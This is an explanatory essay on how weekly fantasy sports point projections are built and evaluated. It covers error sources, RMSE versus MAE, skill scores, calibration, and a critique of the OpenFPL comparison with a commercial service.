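# Weekly point projections in sports: how their error is measured, and whether combining experts with statistical models helps

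## What is a weekly point projection, and where do its errors come from?

A weekly point projection is a single number that forecasts a result in the coming round of games, such as 14.2 fantasy points for a particular receiver or a three-point win for the home team. Many people see these projections through fantasy sports. About 57 million people in the United States and Canada had played in the past year, according to Wicker (2025), in *New FSGA Research Highlights Industry Stability and Next-Generation Growth in Fantasy Sports*, a survey release from the industry's trade association.

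A weekly point projection estimates how many points an athlete will score in a fantasy game that week. In these games, each manager picks a squad of real athletes, who earn points for what they do in real matches. In the usual American football version, a group of friends divides up the players of the National Football League (NFL) so that no two managers hold the same one. Each week, every manager names a starting lineup, and only the starters' points count. The sample squad in *A Genetic Algorithm for Optimizing Fantasy Football Trades with Playoff Biasing* (2025) has 17 players, including five running backs and five wide receivers. A normal lineup doesn't have room for them all, so the manager has to leave out useful players every week. Fantasy Premier League, the English soccer equivalent, has more than 11 million managers (Groos, 2025, *OpenFPL*). They buy their squads under a budget,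 and any number of them can own the same athlete. In both games, managers have to guess each week who will score the most points.

### The arithmetic of a projection

Take a wide receiver, whose main job is to catch passes. Under the general rules in Pro Football Network's *How Fantasy Football Scoring Systems Work*, he earns 1 point for every 10 yards he gains on catches, 6 points for a touchdown (getting the ball into the opponent's end zone), and either 1 point or half a point per catch, depending on the league. Suppose a forecaster expects 70 yards, 5 catches and 0.4 touchdowns. With a full point per catch, the projection is

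70/10 + 5 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 7 + 5 + 2.4 = 14.4.

In a league that gives half a point per catch, the same forecast comes to 11.9 points, so a projection means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule.

The projection of 0.4 touchdowns is an average over the ways the game might go. For example, it could come from a 65% chance of no touchdown, a 30% chance of one and a 5% chance of two. To keep the example simple, yards and catches stay fixed at 70 and 5. The last column shows the error, which is the actual score minus the projection, so a positive error means that the player did better than projected.

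| Touchdowns | Chance | Score | Error against 14.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 12 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 30% | 18 | +3.6 |
| 2 | 5% | 24 | +9.6 |

The average of the three scores, weighted by their chances, is exactly 14.4, which is not one of the scores in the table. The receiver scores less than that in 65% of games, even though the projection is perfect as an average. His median score, with half of the outcomes on either side, is 12.

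In a real game the yards and catches vary too, so a player can score exactly 14.4, for example with 64 yards, two catches and a touchdown. But Fantasy Premier League awards only whole numbers of points, according to the scoring table in the Premier League's *FPL basics explained* (2 for playing an hour, 5 for a midfielder's goal, 3 for an assist), so a player projected for 4.3 points cannot score exactly that.

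Publishers do not always make clear whether their projections are averages or medians. *2025 Fantasy Football Player Projections* (Winks, 2025) averages the season forecasts of ESPN's Mike Clay and Sharp Football's Rich Hribar and describes the results as medians. Clay's own numbers look more like averages. In *Mike Clay's 2026 NFL Projection Guide* (Clay, 2026), the receiving yards for the Carolina Panthers' wide receivers, running backs and tight ends add up to 3,787, which is exactly the passing yardage for the team's two quarterbacks. Totals match like this when the projections are averages, but generally not when they are medians.

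In a real case from the same guide, very close to the invented one, Clay projects 83 catches, 1,190 yards and 6 touchdowns for the Panthers' receiver Tetairoa McMillan. That makes 83 + 119 + 36 = 238 points over 17 games, or 14.0 a game. To turn a rate like this into a weekly projection, a forecaster adjusts it for the opponent and the latest news. The adjustments can be modest. In the weekly table in *A Genetic Algorithm for Optimizing Fantasy Football Trades with Playoff Biasing*, the projection for the Detroit receiver Amon-Ra St. Brown stays between 18.0 and 20.6 points for nine straight weeks, while the one for the Las Vegas running back Ashton Jeanty moves between 12.8 and 17.8. Both ranges are narrower than the six points a touchdown is worth.

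### Who makes the numbers

The most visible projections come from analysts at media companies. ESPN's fantasy football app has more than 14 million players, according to BetaNews' *ESPN Fantasy Football adds AI-powered weekly insights from IBM watsonx*, and Roto Street Journal's *2021 Fantasy Football Projections ft. ESPN’s Mike Clay* (2021) credits Mike Clay with all of ESPN's preseason and weekly projections. These are expert projections, but ESPN describes them as "a mixture of statistical calculations and subjective inputs", as quoted in *Beyond the Expert*, Jayanti's student paper on correcting experts' biases.

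A worked example from the analysts' site Draft Sharks, for the Cleveland running back Nick Chubb, shows where judgement enters a projection. The forecaster starts with the whole team, which should run the ball 440 times and attempt 526 passes, and then assigns Chubb a share of each, 282 of the runs and 7% of the passes, or 37. Chubb had averaged 5.1 yards a run over two seasons, and at that rate 282 runs would yield about 1,440 yards. The shares require judgement, and the rest is multiplication. Draft Sharks chose 7% after weighing Chubb's own recent record, the 15.3% of passes that went to a running back in Minnesota, and the number of good pass-catchers returning to Cleveland, but another forecaster could choose 10% from the same facts.

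A statistical model doesn't allow that, because it computes the projection from data by a fixed rule and nobody edits the result. OpenFPL, the system that Groos built for Fantasy Premier League, works this way. For each outfield player it uses 206 inputs, mostly the records of the player, the team and the opponent averaged over the last 1, 3, 5, 10 and 38 matches. Fifty models, trained on four past seasons, each make a forecast from these inputs, and the median of the fifty forecasts is the projection.

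In practice the two kinds overlap. The commercial soccer services that Groos describes use bookmakers' odds and expert estimates of playing time in their calculations. *Deep Artificial Intelligence for Fantasy Football Language Understanding* (Baughman, Morales and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from IBM and ESPN that takes ESPN's projection as one input and adds signals that software extracts from news stories, podcasts and videos. The system's output is already a combined projection, meaning some kind of average over two or more sources.

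For the results of games, the usual benchmark is the betting line, the margin at which bookmakers take bets on either side. Clay projects Chicago to win its opening game at Carolina by 2.6 points, 23.3 to 20.7. A bookmaker with a similar view might set the line at Chicago by 2.5. A bet on Chicago then pays only if Chicago wins by three or more, and otherwise a bet on Carolina pays. If too much money arrives on one side, the bookmaker can move the line, so it reflects the opinions of many bettors as well as the bookmaker's own calculation. There is some evidence that such prices are hard to beat. Jayanti cites a 2009 study of German soccer by Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera, in which betting odds and prediction markets (where people trade contracts on outcomes) were about equally accurate and both did better than professional tipsters.

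### Three sources of error

Suppose the receiver with the 14.4 projection scores 6.1. The error is −8.3, and the number by itself gives no hint of the cause.

A projection may miss because the player hardly plays, or misses the game through injury, suspension or a coach's wish to rest him. Suppose a receiver with a sore hamstring has a 75% chance of playing and would average 14.4 points if he did. The right projection is 0.75 × 14.4 = 10.8. If he sits out, the error is −10.8, and if he plays, he beats the projection by 3.6 on average. When the team announces its decision, the projection should change to 0 or 14.4, which removes this part of the error. Forecasters therefore keep revising until the last moment. *Optimizing the expected maximum of two linear functions* (2021), a study of lineup choice, uses only the final projections from just before each game, because weather and injury news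 change the earlier ones.

Season forecasts handle the problem more crudely. Clay assumes that regular players appear in all 17 games and advises readers to subtract about two games' worth of statistics for injuries, or three for running backs. Subtracting two games would lower McMillan's projection from 238 points to 210. In soccer, a player may also play only part of a match. The official Fantasy Premier League data list each player's availability as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, but Groos points out that they do not indicate whether a fit player will start, come on as a substitute or rest before a bigger match.

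The forecaster may also have misjudged the player's expected score, the average he would get if the same game were played many times. If the receiver's true average is 11, a projection of 14.4 is 3.4 points too high before the game starts. Misjudging a player's role is an obvious cause. BetIQ's *How We Create Fantasy Football Player Projections* gives the example of the Los Angeles Chargers after their two leading receivers had left. Four others might replace them, and nobody outside the team could be sure how the passes would be divided among them. The site relied on age, past production and the records of similar players, and planned to adjust the shares by hand as news came out of practice.

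It is hard to tell from one result, or even one season, whether a forecaster has made this kind of mistake. Jayanti gives the example of the tight end Kyle Pitts, whom ESPN ranked 17th at his position before the 2025 season and who finished 2nd. Jayanti's statistical model had ranked Pitts 8th, and Jayanti attributes the gap to analysts overreacting to three disappointing years. That could be right, but one can find a player like this after any season, and Pitts's second-place finish was probably partly luck.

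The rest of the error is luck. In the table of touchdowns, the forecaster knows every chance exactly, and the yards and catches in advance, but the projection still misses by 3.1 points on average. Luck matters even more in soccer, because so many of its points depend on single events. The Premier League's *What's new in 2026/27 Fantasy* gives two examples of live scoring. In the first, a team loses its clean sheet in the 88th minute, and each defender still on the pitch loses four points. In the second, a 50th-minute assist by Bruno Fernandes brings him six points, three of them bonus points that another player's goal could then reduce.

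Luck should affect rare events most. In *Evaluation of Prediction/Forecasting Accuracy*, a chapter of a fantasy football textbook, Petersen expects touchdowns to be much harder to predict than yards for this reason, but does not test the claim. Consistent with this expectation, Jayanti's season-long models accounted for 34% to 42% of the variation between players in yardage but only about 20% to 30% in touchdowns. Some of the unexplained variation must come from missing information, though, since the models had no data on coaching changes or injuries.

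A better way to tell the sources of error apart is to see which errors shrink as a match approaches. Groos compared forecasts made one, two and three rounds ahead for the last seven rounds of the 2024–25 Premier League season, scoring them by root-mean-squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error). For players who turned out not to play, the RMSE of the commercial service FPL Review fell 25%, from 0.918 three rounds ahead to 0.689 one round ahead. For players who scored five points or more, it fell only from 5.197 to 5.172. OpenFPL's RMSE fell 15% for the absent players and hardly changed for the high scorers. Two more weeks of news made it much easier to predict who would be absent but barely helped predict who would score highly.

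That suggests luck is the main obstacle to projecting high scorers, but there are two cautions. Groos sorted the players by the points they went on to score, and any forecast of an average will be too low for a group picked because they did well, so the size of those errors is not evidence of bad forecasting. Both systems may also have lacked useful information that two weeks of ordinary news would not supply.

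Better forecasting can reduce the errors that come from absences and misjudged averages, but not those that come from luck. Averaging several forecasters' projections does not cancel luck either, because a late touchdown throws them all off in the same direction. What counts as luck depends a little on what the forecaster knows. An outsider may see a coach's decision to feature a particular receiver as chance when the coach had planned it, though even the coach cannot foresee a dropped ball.

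So a manager whose player was projected to score 14.4 points and scored 6.1 has learned very little about the source of the projection. It takes many player-weeks (one player in one week) to tell a bad projection from bad luck, and the answer can depend on how the errors are measured. The first question is therefore how to judge projections. The second is whether combining a statistical model with the experts' projections is more accurate than using either one alone. Managers already answer the second question informally, since they consult 3.9 sources on average, according to Baughman and colleagues.

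## What does root-mean-squared error measure, and what can it hide?

Judging a source of projections over many player-weeks means combining hundreds of misses into one number, usually the RMSE. The main alternative is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of a miss. The two can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, and neither means much unless the reader knows which players it covers.

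### How to calculate them

For n player-weeks with errors e₁ to eₙ, the formulas are

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The vertical bars drop any minus sign. Here are five players in one week:

| Player | Projection | Result | Error | Size of miss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 10 | +2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 31 | +16 | 16 | 256 |
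| D | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misses add up to 25, so the MAE is 25/5 = 5.0. The squared misses add up to 285 and average 57, so the RMSE is √57, or 7.55. Player C's big game accounts for 64% of the total miss but 90% of the squared error.

Suppose the forecaster could have improved these projections in one of two ways. Getting A, B, D and E exactly right, with C still at 15, would have cut the MAE to 3.2 but the RMSE only to 7.16. Raising C's projection to 20 and leaving the others alone would have cut the MAE to 4.0 and the RMSE to 5.48. Fixing the four small misses is therefore better by MAE, while shrinking the large one is better by RMSE.

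RMSE is never smaller than the average miss, MAE, though people often confuse the two. They are equal only when every miss is the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, MAE is about 0.80 times RMSE (the exact factor is √(2/π)). In *Fantasy Football Prediction* (Lutz, 2015), the best version of one model for projecting NFL quarterbacks' scores had an RMSE of 7.76 and an MAE of 6.22, which is also a ratio of 0.80. In the table above the ratio is 0.66, because one miss is so much larger than the others.

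Percentage errors, which are common in business forecasting, don't work well here. As Petersen points out, they are undefined when the actual result is zero, and fantasy players often score zero.

### The best projection depends on the measure

If a player is equally likely to score 2, 4, 6, 8 or 30 points, his mean score is 10 and his median is 6. A forecaster who knows these odds still has to publish one number, and the best number depends on how error is measured.

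| Projection | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 | 11.83 |
| 6 (median) | 6.4 | 10.95 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 10.39 |
| 10 (mean) | 8.0 | 10.20 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 10.39 |

Suppose a player is equally likely to score 2, 4, 6, 8 or 30 points. Mean absolute error (MAE) is lowest when the projection is the median, 6. Raising the projection to 7 moves it one point closer to 8 and 30 but one point further from the other three scores, so the average miss grows. How far away the 30 is doesn't affect that result, but it does affect root-mean-squared error (RMSE). The average squared error is 104 + (projection − 10)², which is lowest when the projection equals the mean, 10. The 104 comes from luck, and no projection can remove it.

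Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, explains that the same rule holds for any set of possible scores. The mean gives the lowest expected squared error, and the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. Gneiting also shows that judging a forecast by an error measure that doesn't match it can be badly misleading. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process behind the price and always gives its true mean, while another forecasts 0.05 every day. The constant forecaster has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 to 0.97), but the informed forecaster has a much lower squared error (5.07 to 7.61). The informed forecaster would have had the lower absolute error too, at 0.86, by giving the median instead.

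Gneiting recommends announcing the error measure in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean. Otherwise, two fantasy sites with the same information can get different scores because one publishes the mean and the other the median. The receiver from the touchdown example has a mean of 14.4 points and a median of 12. Publishing the mean gives an MAE of 3.1 and an RMSE of 3.5, while publishing the median gives an MAE of 2.4 and an RMSE of 4.2.

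For most lineup decisions the mean is more useful than the median, because a lineup's expected total is the sum of its players' means. Medians don't add up this way. Suppose the alternative to the 2-4-6-8-30 player is one who scores exactly 8 every week. A manager who went by medians would start the steady player, 8 against 6, and lose two points a week on average, or 34 over a 17-game season. The steady player can still be the better choice in some weeks, such as when the manager needs only 8 points to win the match.

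RMSE weights large errors more heavily than mean absolute error (MAE) does. Petersen prefers this for season projections because it matters more to tell a 200-point player from a 150-point player than to tell 10 points from 0. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that the choice should depend on the shape of the errors. If they form a bell curve, the model with the lowest RMSE is the one most likely to have produced the data. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, it is the model with the lowest MAE. When the errors fit neither shape, Hodson recommends other measures. Fantasy scores are lopsided and often exactly zero, so on this argument neither measure is ideal. But Hodson is asking which model best accounts for the data, while a manager mostly wants a good estimate of the mean, and squared error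 works for that whatever the shape. However, a few huge games can swing the RMSE, so it takes more player-weeks to get a stable comparison.

The measures also disagree on real data. Ramezani and Dinh (2025), in *A data-driven framework for team selection in Fantasy Premier League*, compared four regression models on the 2023–24 season. The model with the lowest RMSE, 1.062, had the highest MAE, 0.709. Another had an RMSE of 1.090 and an MAE of 0.656. The researchers then used each model to pick a squad and held it for the last 12 rounds. The low-RMSE model's squad scored 556 points, and the other three scored between 640 and 687. The lowest RMSE did not produce the best team here, though a single squad's score over 12 rounds depends a great deal on luck.

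### Why RMSEs from different studies are not comparable

Lutz's RMSE for quarterbacks is more than seven times that of Ramezani and Dinh's models, but the difference has almost nothing to do with who forecasts better.

Part of the difference comes from how the games award points. A quarterback often scores 20 points or more, whereas a Premier League midfielder who plays the whole match and does nothing special gets 2. Even within American football, leagues differ in their scoring rules. Position matters too, because projections can miss by more for players who score more.

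The choice of players, or player pool, usually matters most. Suppose we add fifteen benchwarmers to the five players above, whose RMSE is 7.55. Each benchwarmer is projected for 0.5 points and scores zero, which adds 0.25 to the total squared error. The total rises only from 285 to 288.75, but the average is now over twenty players. The RMSE therefore falls to 3.80 and the MAE falls from 5.0 to 1.6, although the projections for the five players who matter are no better.

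Premier League clubs can use at most 320 players in a normal round (eleven starters and five substitutes for each of twenty clubs), so more than 500 of the 832 candidates on Ramezani and Dinh's list score nothing. Lutz counted only quarterbacks who threw at least five passes in the game, which excluded nearly everyone who is easy to project. Restricting the test further to the season's 24 best quarterbacks barely changed the result.

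The pool of players can also affect which forecaster looks better. A Princeton senior thesis, *Inside the Huddle* (2026), built a statistical model for running backs, wide receivers and tight ends (who both block and catch) and compared it with ESPN's projections for the 2025 NFL season. The model's mean absolute error was 2.909 points, against ESPN's 3.074. Much of that advantage disappeared when the comparison covered only players who took the field, because the model's strength lay partly in anticipating who would play. This helps a fantasy manager who sets a lineup on Thursday and doesn't update it, but one who checks the list of absentees just before kickoff already has the same information.

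Even a simple average error depends on which players are included. *Are ESPN's fantasy football projections accurate?* (2014), by the consultancy Datascope, found that ESPN's weekly projections were 0.34 points too high on average for all players projected to score at least one point, but 1.40 points too high for the 190 or so players a week who might plausibly start on a fantasy team.

### Baselines and skill scores

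Since an RMSE means little by itself, a good study compares it with the RMSE of a naive baseline on the same players. The usual baseline is a player's average over his last few games, which anyone can calculate. The comparison gives a skill score:

skill = 1 − (average squared error of the projections) / (average squared error of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 means perfect projections, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse. Suppose the baseline is each player's recent average, and players A to E averaged 10, 9, 12, 7 and 9. The baseline would miss by −1, +1, +19, −5 and +1, for a total squared error of 389. The projections' total is 285, so their skill score is 1 − 285/389 = 0.27. Some studies instead report the percentage reduction in RMSE, which is smaller for the same projections (14% here).

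The baseline has to be reasonable. Petersen describes a relative of the skill score, the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE by the average distance between the players' results and the overall mean. Projecting the same number for everybody would give a value of about 1. The value is 0.67 for the five players and falls to 0.34 when the fifteen benchwarmers are added, but only because the projections now get credit for predicting that benchwarmers score less than stars. A recent average already reflects that difference, so it is a tougher and more useful baseline.

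### OpenFPL against a paid service

The test of OpenFPL, Groos's system for Fantasy Premier League, includes both a baseline and a serious competitor, and it shows how hard a table of RMSEs is to interpret.

Groos built OpenFPL to test whether a free system could match the commercial ones. It uses only public data, from the official game and from Understat, a website with detailed match statistics such as the quality of the chances a player gets. It doesn't use bookmakers' odds or paid forecasts of playing time. Each position has its own set of models, including one for assistant managers, a category the game had recently added. Groos divided the 26 clubs from the four training seasons into five groups and kept the ten best candidates from a search on each, which gives fifty models for each position.

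Groos finished developing OpenFPL before collecting any data from the 2024–25 season. For gameweeks 32 to 38, OpenFPL made its projections the day before each deadline, and Groos recorded the projections of FPL Review's Massive Data Model, a paid service, at the same time. The baseline was each player's average over his last five matches. This forward test is a strong design because nobody could adjust OpenFPL to fit the results, but it covered only seven rounds.

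The table gives the RMSE in each of Groos's groups for projections one round ahead, with MAE in brackets.

| Group | Five-match average | FPL Review | OpenFPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not play | 0.791 (0.270) | 0.689 (0.237) | 0.818 (0.427) |
| Played, 2 points or fewer | 1.400 (0.652) | 1.189 (0.597) | 1.291 (0.749) |
| 3 or 4 points | 2.136 (1.645) | 1.594 (1.227) | 1.517 (1.127) |
| 5 points or more | 5.613 (4.709) | 5.172 (4.381) | 5.142 (4.317) |

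FPL Review has the lowest RMSE in the two low-scoring groups, and OpenFPL has the lowest in the two high-scoring ones. The same pattern holds two and three rounds ahead. Groos concludes that OpenFPL matches the paid service overall and beats it on the players who matter most. Groos also writes that both systems beat the five-match average in every group, but OpenFPL did slightly worse than that average for players who did not play, both one and two rounds ahead.

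The paper gives no RMSE for all players together and no count of players in each group, so the claim about overall accuracy is hard to check directly. The table does show that OpenFPL's average squared error per player is at least 0.19 higher than FPL Review's in the two low-scoring groups and at most 0.31 lower in the two high-scoring groups. OpenFPL could therefore be more accurate overall only if more than 38% of the players scored three points or more. If the test covered whole squads, the true share must have been far lower. Suppose 60% did not play, 25% played for two points or fewer, 5% scored three or four, and 10% scored five or more. The RMSEs would then be 1.85 for FPL Review, 1.89 for OpenFPL and 2.06 for the five-match average, giving FPL Review a skill score of about 19% and OpenFPL about 16%. FPL Review's RMSE would be only about 2% lower, so "comparable" is a fair description,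 and that result is impressive for a free system built on public data.

The claim about high scorers is much weaker. In the top group, OpenFPL's lead is 0.03 points on an RMSE of more than 5. In Groos's breakdown by position, OpenFPL leads only for midfielders (5.27 against 5.56) and assistant managers. FPL Review did better for goalkeepers, defenders and forwards who scored five or more, and its lead for forwards was large (4.62 against 5.24). The breakdown also contains at least one misprint, since it gives the five-match average for forwards an MAE of 5.013 and an RMSE of 3.533 in one group, and RMSE cannot be lower than MAE. But the way the groups are defined is a bigger problem for the claim.

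### The forecaster's dilemma

In the earlier example, a player is equally likely to score 2, 4, 6, 8 or 30 points. Over all weeks, an honest forecaster who always projects 10 has an RMSE of 10.2, while an exaggerator who always projects 20 has an RMSE of 14.3. But in the weeks when the player scores 30, the honest forecaster misses by 20 and the exaggerator by only 10. Anyone who judged them on those weeks alone would wrongly conclude that the exaggerator was better at predicting big games.

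*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the trap of judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes. Its simulation compares a perfect forecaster, who knows everything that can be known about each outcome in advance, with an "extremist", who adds 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Across all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster has a mean absolute error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist does better, with 1.16 against 1.35. A forecaster who knows that only the extreme cases will count therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and an honest one will look bad. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict. If the forecasts could determine most of the result in advance, the perfect forecaster would do better on the extreme cases too. Fantasy points are very hard to predict, so the trap is a serious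 one here.

Groos's groups have this flaw because a player belongs to the top group only if he went on to score at least five points. A system that raises every projection slightly will do better in that group and worse among the players who score nothing.

There is evidence that OpenFPL projects higher scores than FPL Review. Players who did not play scored exactly zero, so the MAE for that group is the average projection, which was 0.43 for OpenFPL and 0.24 for FPL Review. In the top group almost every projection is too low, so a smaller MAE mostly means a higher projection, and OpenFPL's were higher by roughly 0.06. OpenFPL's projections therefore exceeded FPL Review's by about three times as much for players who did not play as for players who scored heavily, the opposite of what we would expect if OpenFPL were better at identifying high scorers. Midfielders are a partial exception. OpenFPL's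 projections were about 0.36 higher for those who scored heavily and 0.22 higher for those who did not play, so it may have some skill at identifying high-scoring midfielders.

The training method probably explains part of this. Groos wanted the system to do well on high scorers, so training gave more weight to matches with rare scores, which are mostly high. Suppose the imaginary player's 30-point game counts three times and the others once. The weighted average of his scores is (2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 3 × 30)/7 = 15.7, so a model that minimises the weighted squared error will project 15.7 for a player who averages 10. Lerch and colleagues show that, in general, when the weight depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected accuracy score is a distorted version of the truth.

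Groos also attributes OpenFPL's weak results on low scorers to its lack of playing-time forecasts, which is surely part of the explanation. But uncertainty about who will play should, by itself, make projections too high for players who sit out and too low for those who start, and OpenFPL's projections were higher than FPL Review's for both low and high scorers.

Grouping players by their projections is a fairer way to look at high scorers, and managers can use the result because projections are available before the match. Lerch and colleagues point out that this grouping doesn't create the dilemma, because if a forecast is honest, the players projected for about 6 should average about 6. When two systems are compared, the players should be chosen using something neither system controls, such as price or recent average. Otherwise a forecaster can move a projection past the cutoff to bring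 a favourable case into the test.

It is also possible to keep every player in the test and put the emphasis on high scores. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, splits the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, such that an honest mean is still the best forecast for each part. For a threshold a, a projection x and a result y, the high part is

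(y − a)² if y is at least a, otherwise 0,

minus, if x is at least a, the quantity (x − a)² + 2(y − x)(x − a).

With a threshold of 10 and the same imaginary player, the honest projection of 10 gets a penalty of 400 in the 30-point game and 0 in the others, an average of 80. The exaggerated projection of 20 gets a penalty of only 100 in the 30-point game, but 260, 220, 180 and 140 in the other four, an average of 180. The exaggerated projection still does better in the big game, but it is now penalized in the weeks without one. Taggart, who works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, designed the method for events such as heavy rain, but nothing in it is specific to weather. It would be a good way to retest OpenFPL's claim.

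The best-known accuracy contest in fantasy football has a mild version of the same problem. FantasyPros, a site that collects experts' rankings, graded more than 150 experts in 2025. It converts each rank into projected points and measures the absolute error, so the contest is closer to MAE than to RMSE. In an example from Martin's *How do you measure the in-season accuracy of fantasy football experts?*, ranking a receiver 28th counts as projecting 8.1 points, so if he scores 14.3, the expert's error is 6.2. The pool for each position consists of everyone above a certain place in the experts' consensus, such as the top 40 running backs, plus everyone who finished above that place. According to FantasyPros' *2025 Fantasy Football Rankings* (2026), this includes both surprise stars and surprise flops while leaving out irrelevant players.

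A running back whom the consensus ranks 60th enters the pool only if he has a great week, and then the experts who ranked him highest gain. The contest penalizes experts for putting a player in the top 40 who doesn't end up in the pool, but not for putting him 41st. An expert can therefore rank a long shot 41st instead of 60th at little risk. Taggart describes the same trick for rain forecasts. If an hour counts only when a forecast or the actual rainfall reaches 20 millimetres, a clever forecaster will sometimes forecast 19.9. The trick is worth less in a ranking contest, because only one player can be ranked 41st and each long shot who moves up pushes another one down.

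## Are projections right on average?

RMSE measures the size of a source's errors but not their direction. The simplest check on direction is the bias, or average error. But a source can have a bias of zero while projecting two points too many for every star and slightly too few for everyone else, so a better check is to calculate the bias separately for high, middle and low projections.

Point projections are calibrated if players projected for about 15 points average about 15, those projected for about 5 average about 5, and so on. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a calibrated forecast as one that people can take at face value.

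Perfectly calibrated projections can still be useless, as when the average player scores 10 points and a forecaster projects 10 for everybody. Petersen therefore separates calibration from discrimination, which for point projections means how closely projections and results rise and fall together.

### Checking calibration

One check sorts player-weeks into groups by projected score and compares each group's projection with its average result. Here is an invented set of 200 player-weeks:

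| Projection | Player-weeks | Average result | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 6 | +1 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 40 | 14 | −1 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | −2 |

The 80 extra points in the lowest group cancel the 80 missing points in the top two, so the bias is zero, but the projections are still miscalibrated. The groups have to be based on the projections rather than the results because of the forecaster's dilemma.

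This check needs a lot of data. If single results in the top group typically land about 7 points from the group's true average, the average of 20 results can be 3 points off by chance. The 2-point gap for the stars might therefore be due to chance. With 500 results, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points.

The choice of groups can also change whether projections look right on average. Gneiting and Resin avoid that choice by ranking everyone by projection and merging neighbours whenever the average result falls as the projection rises. For example, if equal numbers of players are projected for 11, 12 and 13 points, and their results average 12, 10 and 14, the first two groups merge into one that averages 11. Merging continues until the average result never falls as the projection rises.

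The other check is a regression, which fits a straight line that predicts the result from the projection. For the table above, the line is

result = 2 + 0.8 × projection.

Calibrated projections would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means high projections are too high and low ones too low, at least when the overall bias is small. Here a projection of 20 should have been 18, and a projection of 5 should have been 6. A slope above 1 means the projections for good and bad players are too close together. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is not 0, high and low projections are off by the same amount on average. A straight line can miss a curved pattern, so Petersen also recommends plotting a smoothed curve.

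Petersen calls a slope below 1 overextremity and considers it the most common fault in experts' predictions. That judgement is based on research in fields such as medicine and economics, so it is a reason to check fantasy projections for the same fault but doesn't show that they have it.

### How much miscalibration adds to RMSE

The average squared error splits into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + (s_p − r s_y)² + (1 − r²) s_y²

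Here s_p and s_y are the spreads (standard deviations) of the projections and the results, and r is the correlation between them, which is 1 if they move together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The formula follows from the fact that the average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors. That variance is s_p² + s_y² − 2 r s_p s_y, and adding and subtracting r² s_y² splits it into the formula's last two parts.

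The projections in the table have a spread of 5. Suppose the results have a spread of 8 and the correlation is 0.5. Then the average squared error is

0 + (5 − 0.5 × 8)² + (1 − 0.25) × 64 = 0 + 1 + 48 = 49,

and the RMSE is 7.0. The 1 is the cost of the wrong slope. It also equals the average of the squared group errors in the table, weighted by the number of player-weeks. The 48 is what remains after perfect recalibration, partly because of luck and partly because the forecaster doesn't know enough about the players.

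The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Projections | Bias² | Spread part | Remainder | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 1 | 48 | 7.00 |
| Perfectly recalibrated (spread 4) | 0 | 0 | 48 | 6.93 |
| All 1.4 points higher | 1.96 | 1 | 48 | 7.14 |
| Spread 8, the same as the results | 0 | 16 | 48 | 8.00 |
| Correlation 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 | 44.64 | 6.71 |

Perfect recalibration lowers the RMSE by only 1%, while a small improvement in the correlation lowers it by 4%. A site can therefore project star players two points too high and still rank well on RMSE, so calibration needs to be checked separately.

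Calibrated projections also vary less than results do, with a spread of 4 against 8 in this example. A site that never projects anyone for 35 points isn't necessarily wrong, even though players sometimes score 35. Stretching its projections to match the spread of the results would raise its RMSE to 8.00, the same as projecting the average for everyone.

### What the tests have found

Datascope found that ESPN's weekly projections for the first 14 weeks of the 2014 NFL season were too high by an average of 0.34 points (±0.20) for the whole list and 1.40 points (±0.25) for the 190 or so relevant players. The analysts estimated these margins, which show how much each average could vary by chance, by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the observed errors and calculated the average of each.

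The two figures suggest that high projections were too high and low ones too low, as happens when the slope is below 1, though Datascope did not run the regression. The relevant players, who had the highest projections at each position, together scored about 266 points a week less than projected (190 × 1.40), yet the whole list was too high by only 0.34 points per player. Unless the other players beat their projections on average, the list would need about 780 players, or 24 for every NFL team, which is far too many. If it had 350 players, the other 160 beat their projections by an average of about 0.9 points.

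Datascope also found that ESPN's projections were too high 60% of the time. This is weaker evidence because fantasy scores are lopsided, so even a perfect projection can be too high most of the time, as in the touchdown example.

Another source, the data company FantasyData, had no detectable bias. *Optimizing the expected maximum of two linear functions* compared its projections with actual scores for 2014 to 2017, using 11,785 cases in which a player was projected to score more than 5 points. The 95% interval for the average gap, projection minus result, ran from −0.21 to +0.07 points. The width of that interval implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points, so the projections were about right on average but often far off for a single player.

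That sample has roughly 170 players a week, about as many as Datascope's relevant group. The results could differ because one source is more accurate on average, but timing may also matter. The FantasyData projections were the final ones before each game, after the last injury news. Datascope did not report when ESPN's numbers became final or how it treated players who dropped out late. The FantasyData check also covers only the overall average, so the highest projections could still have been too high.

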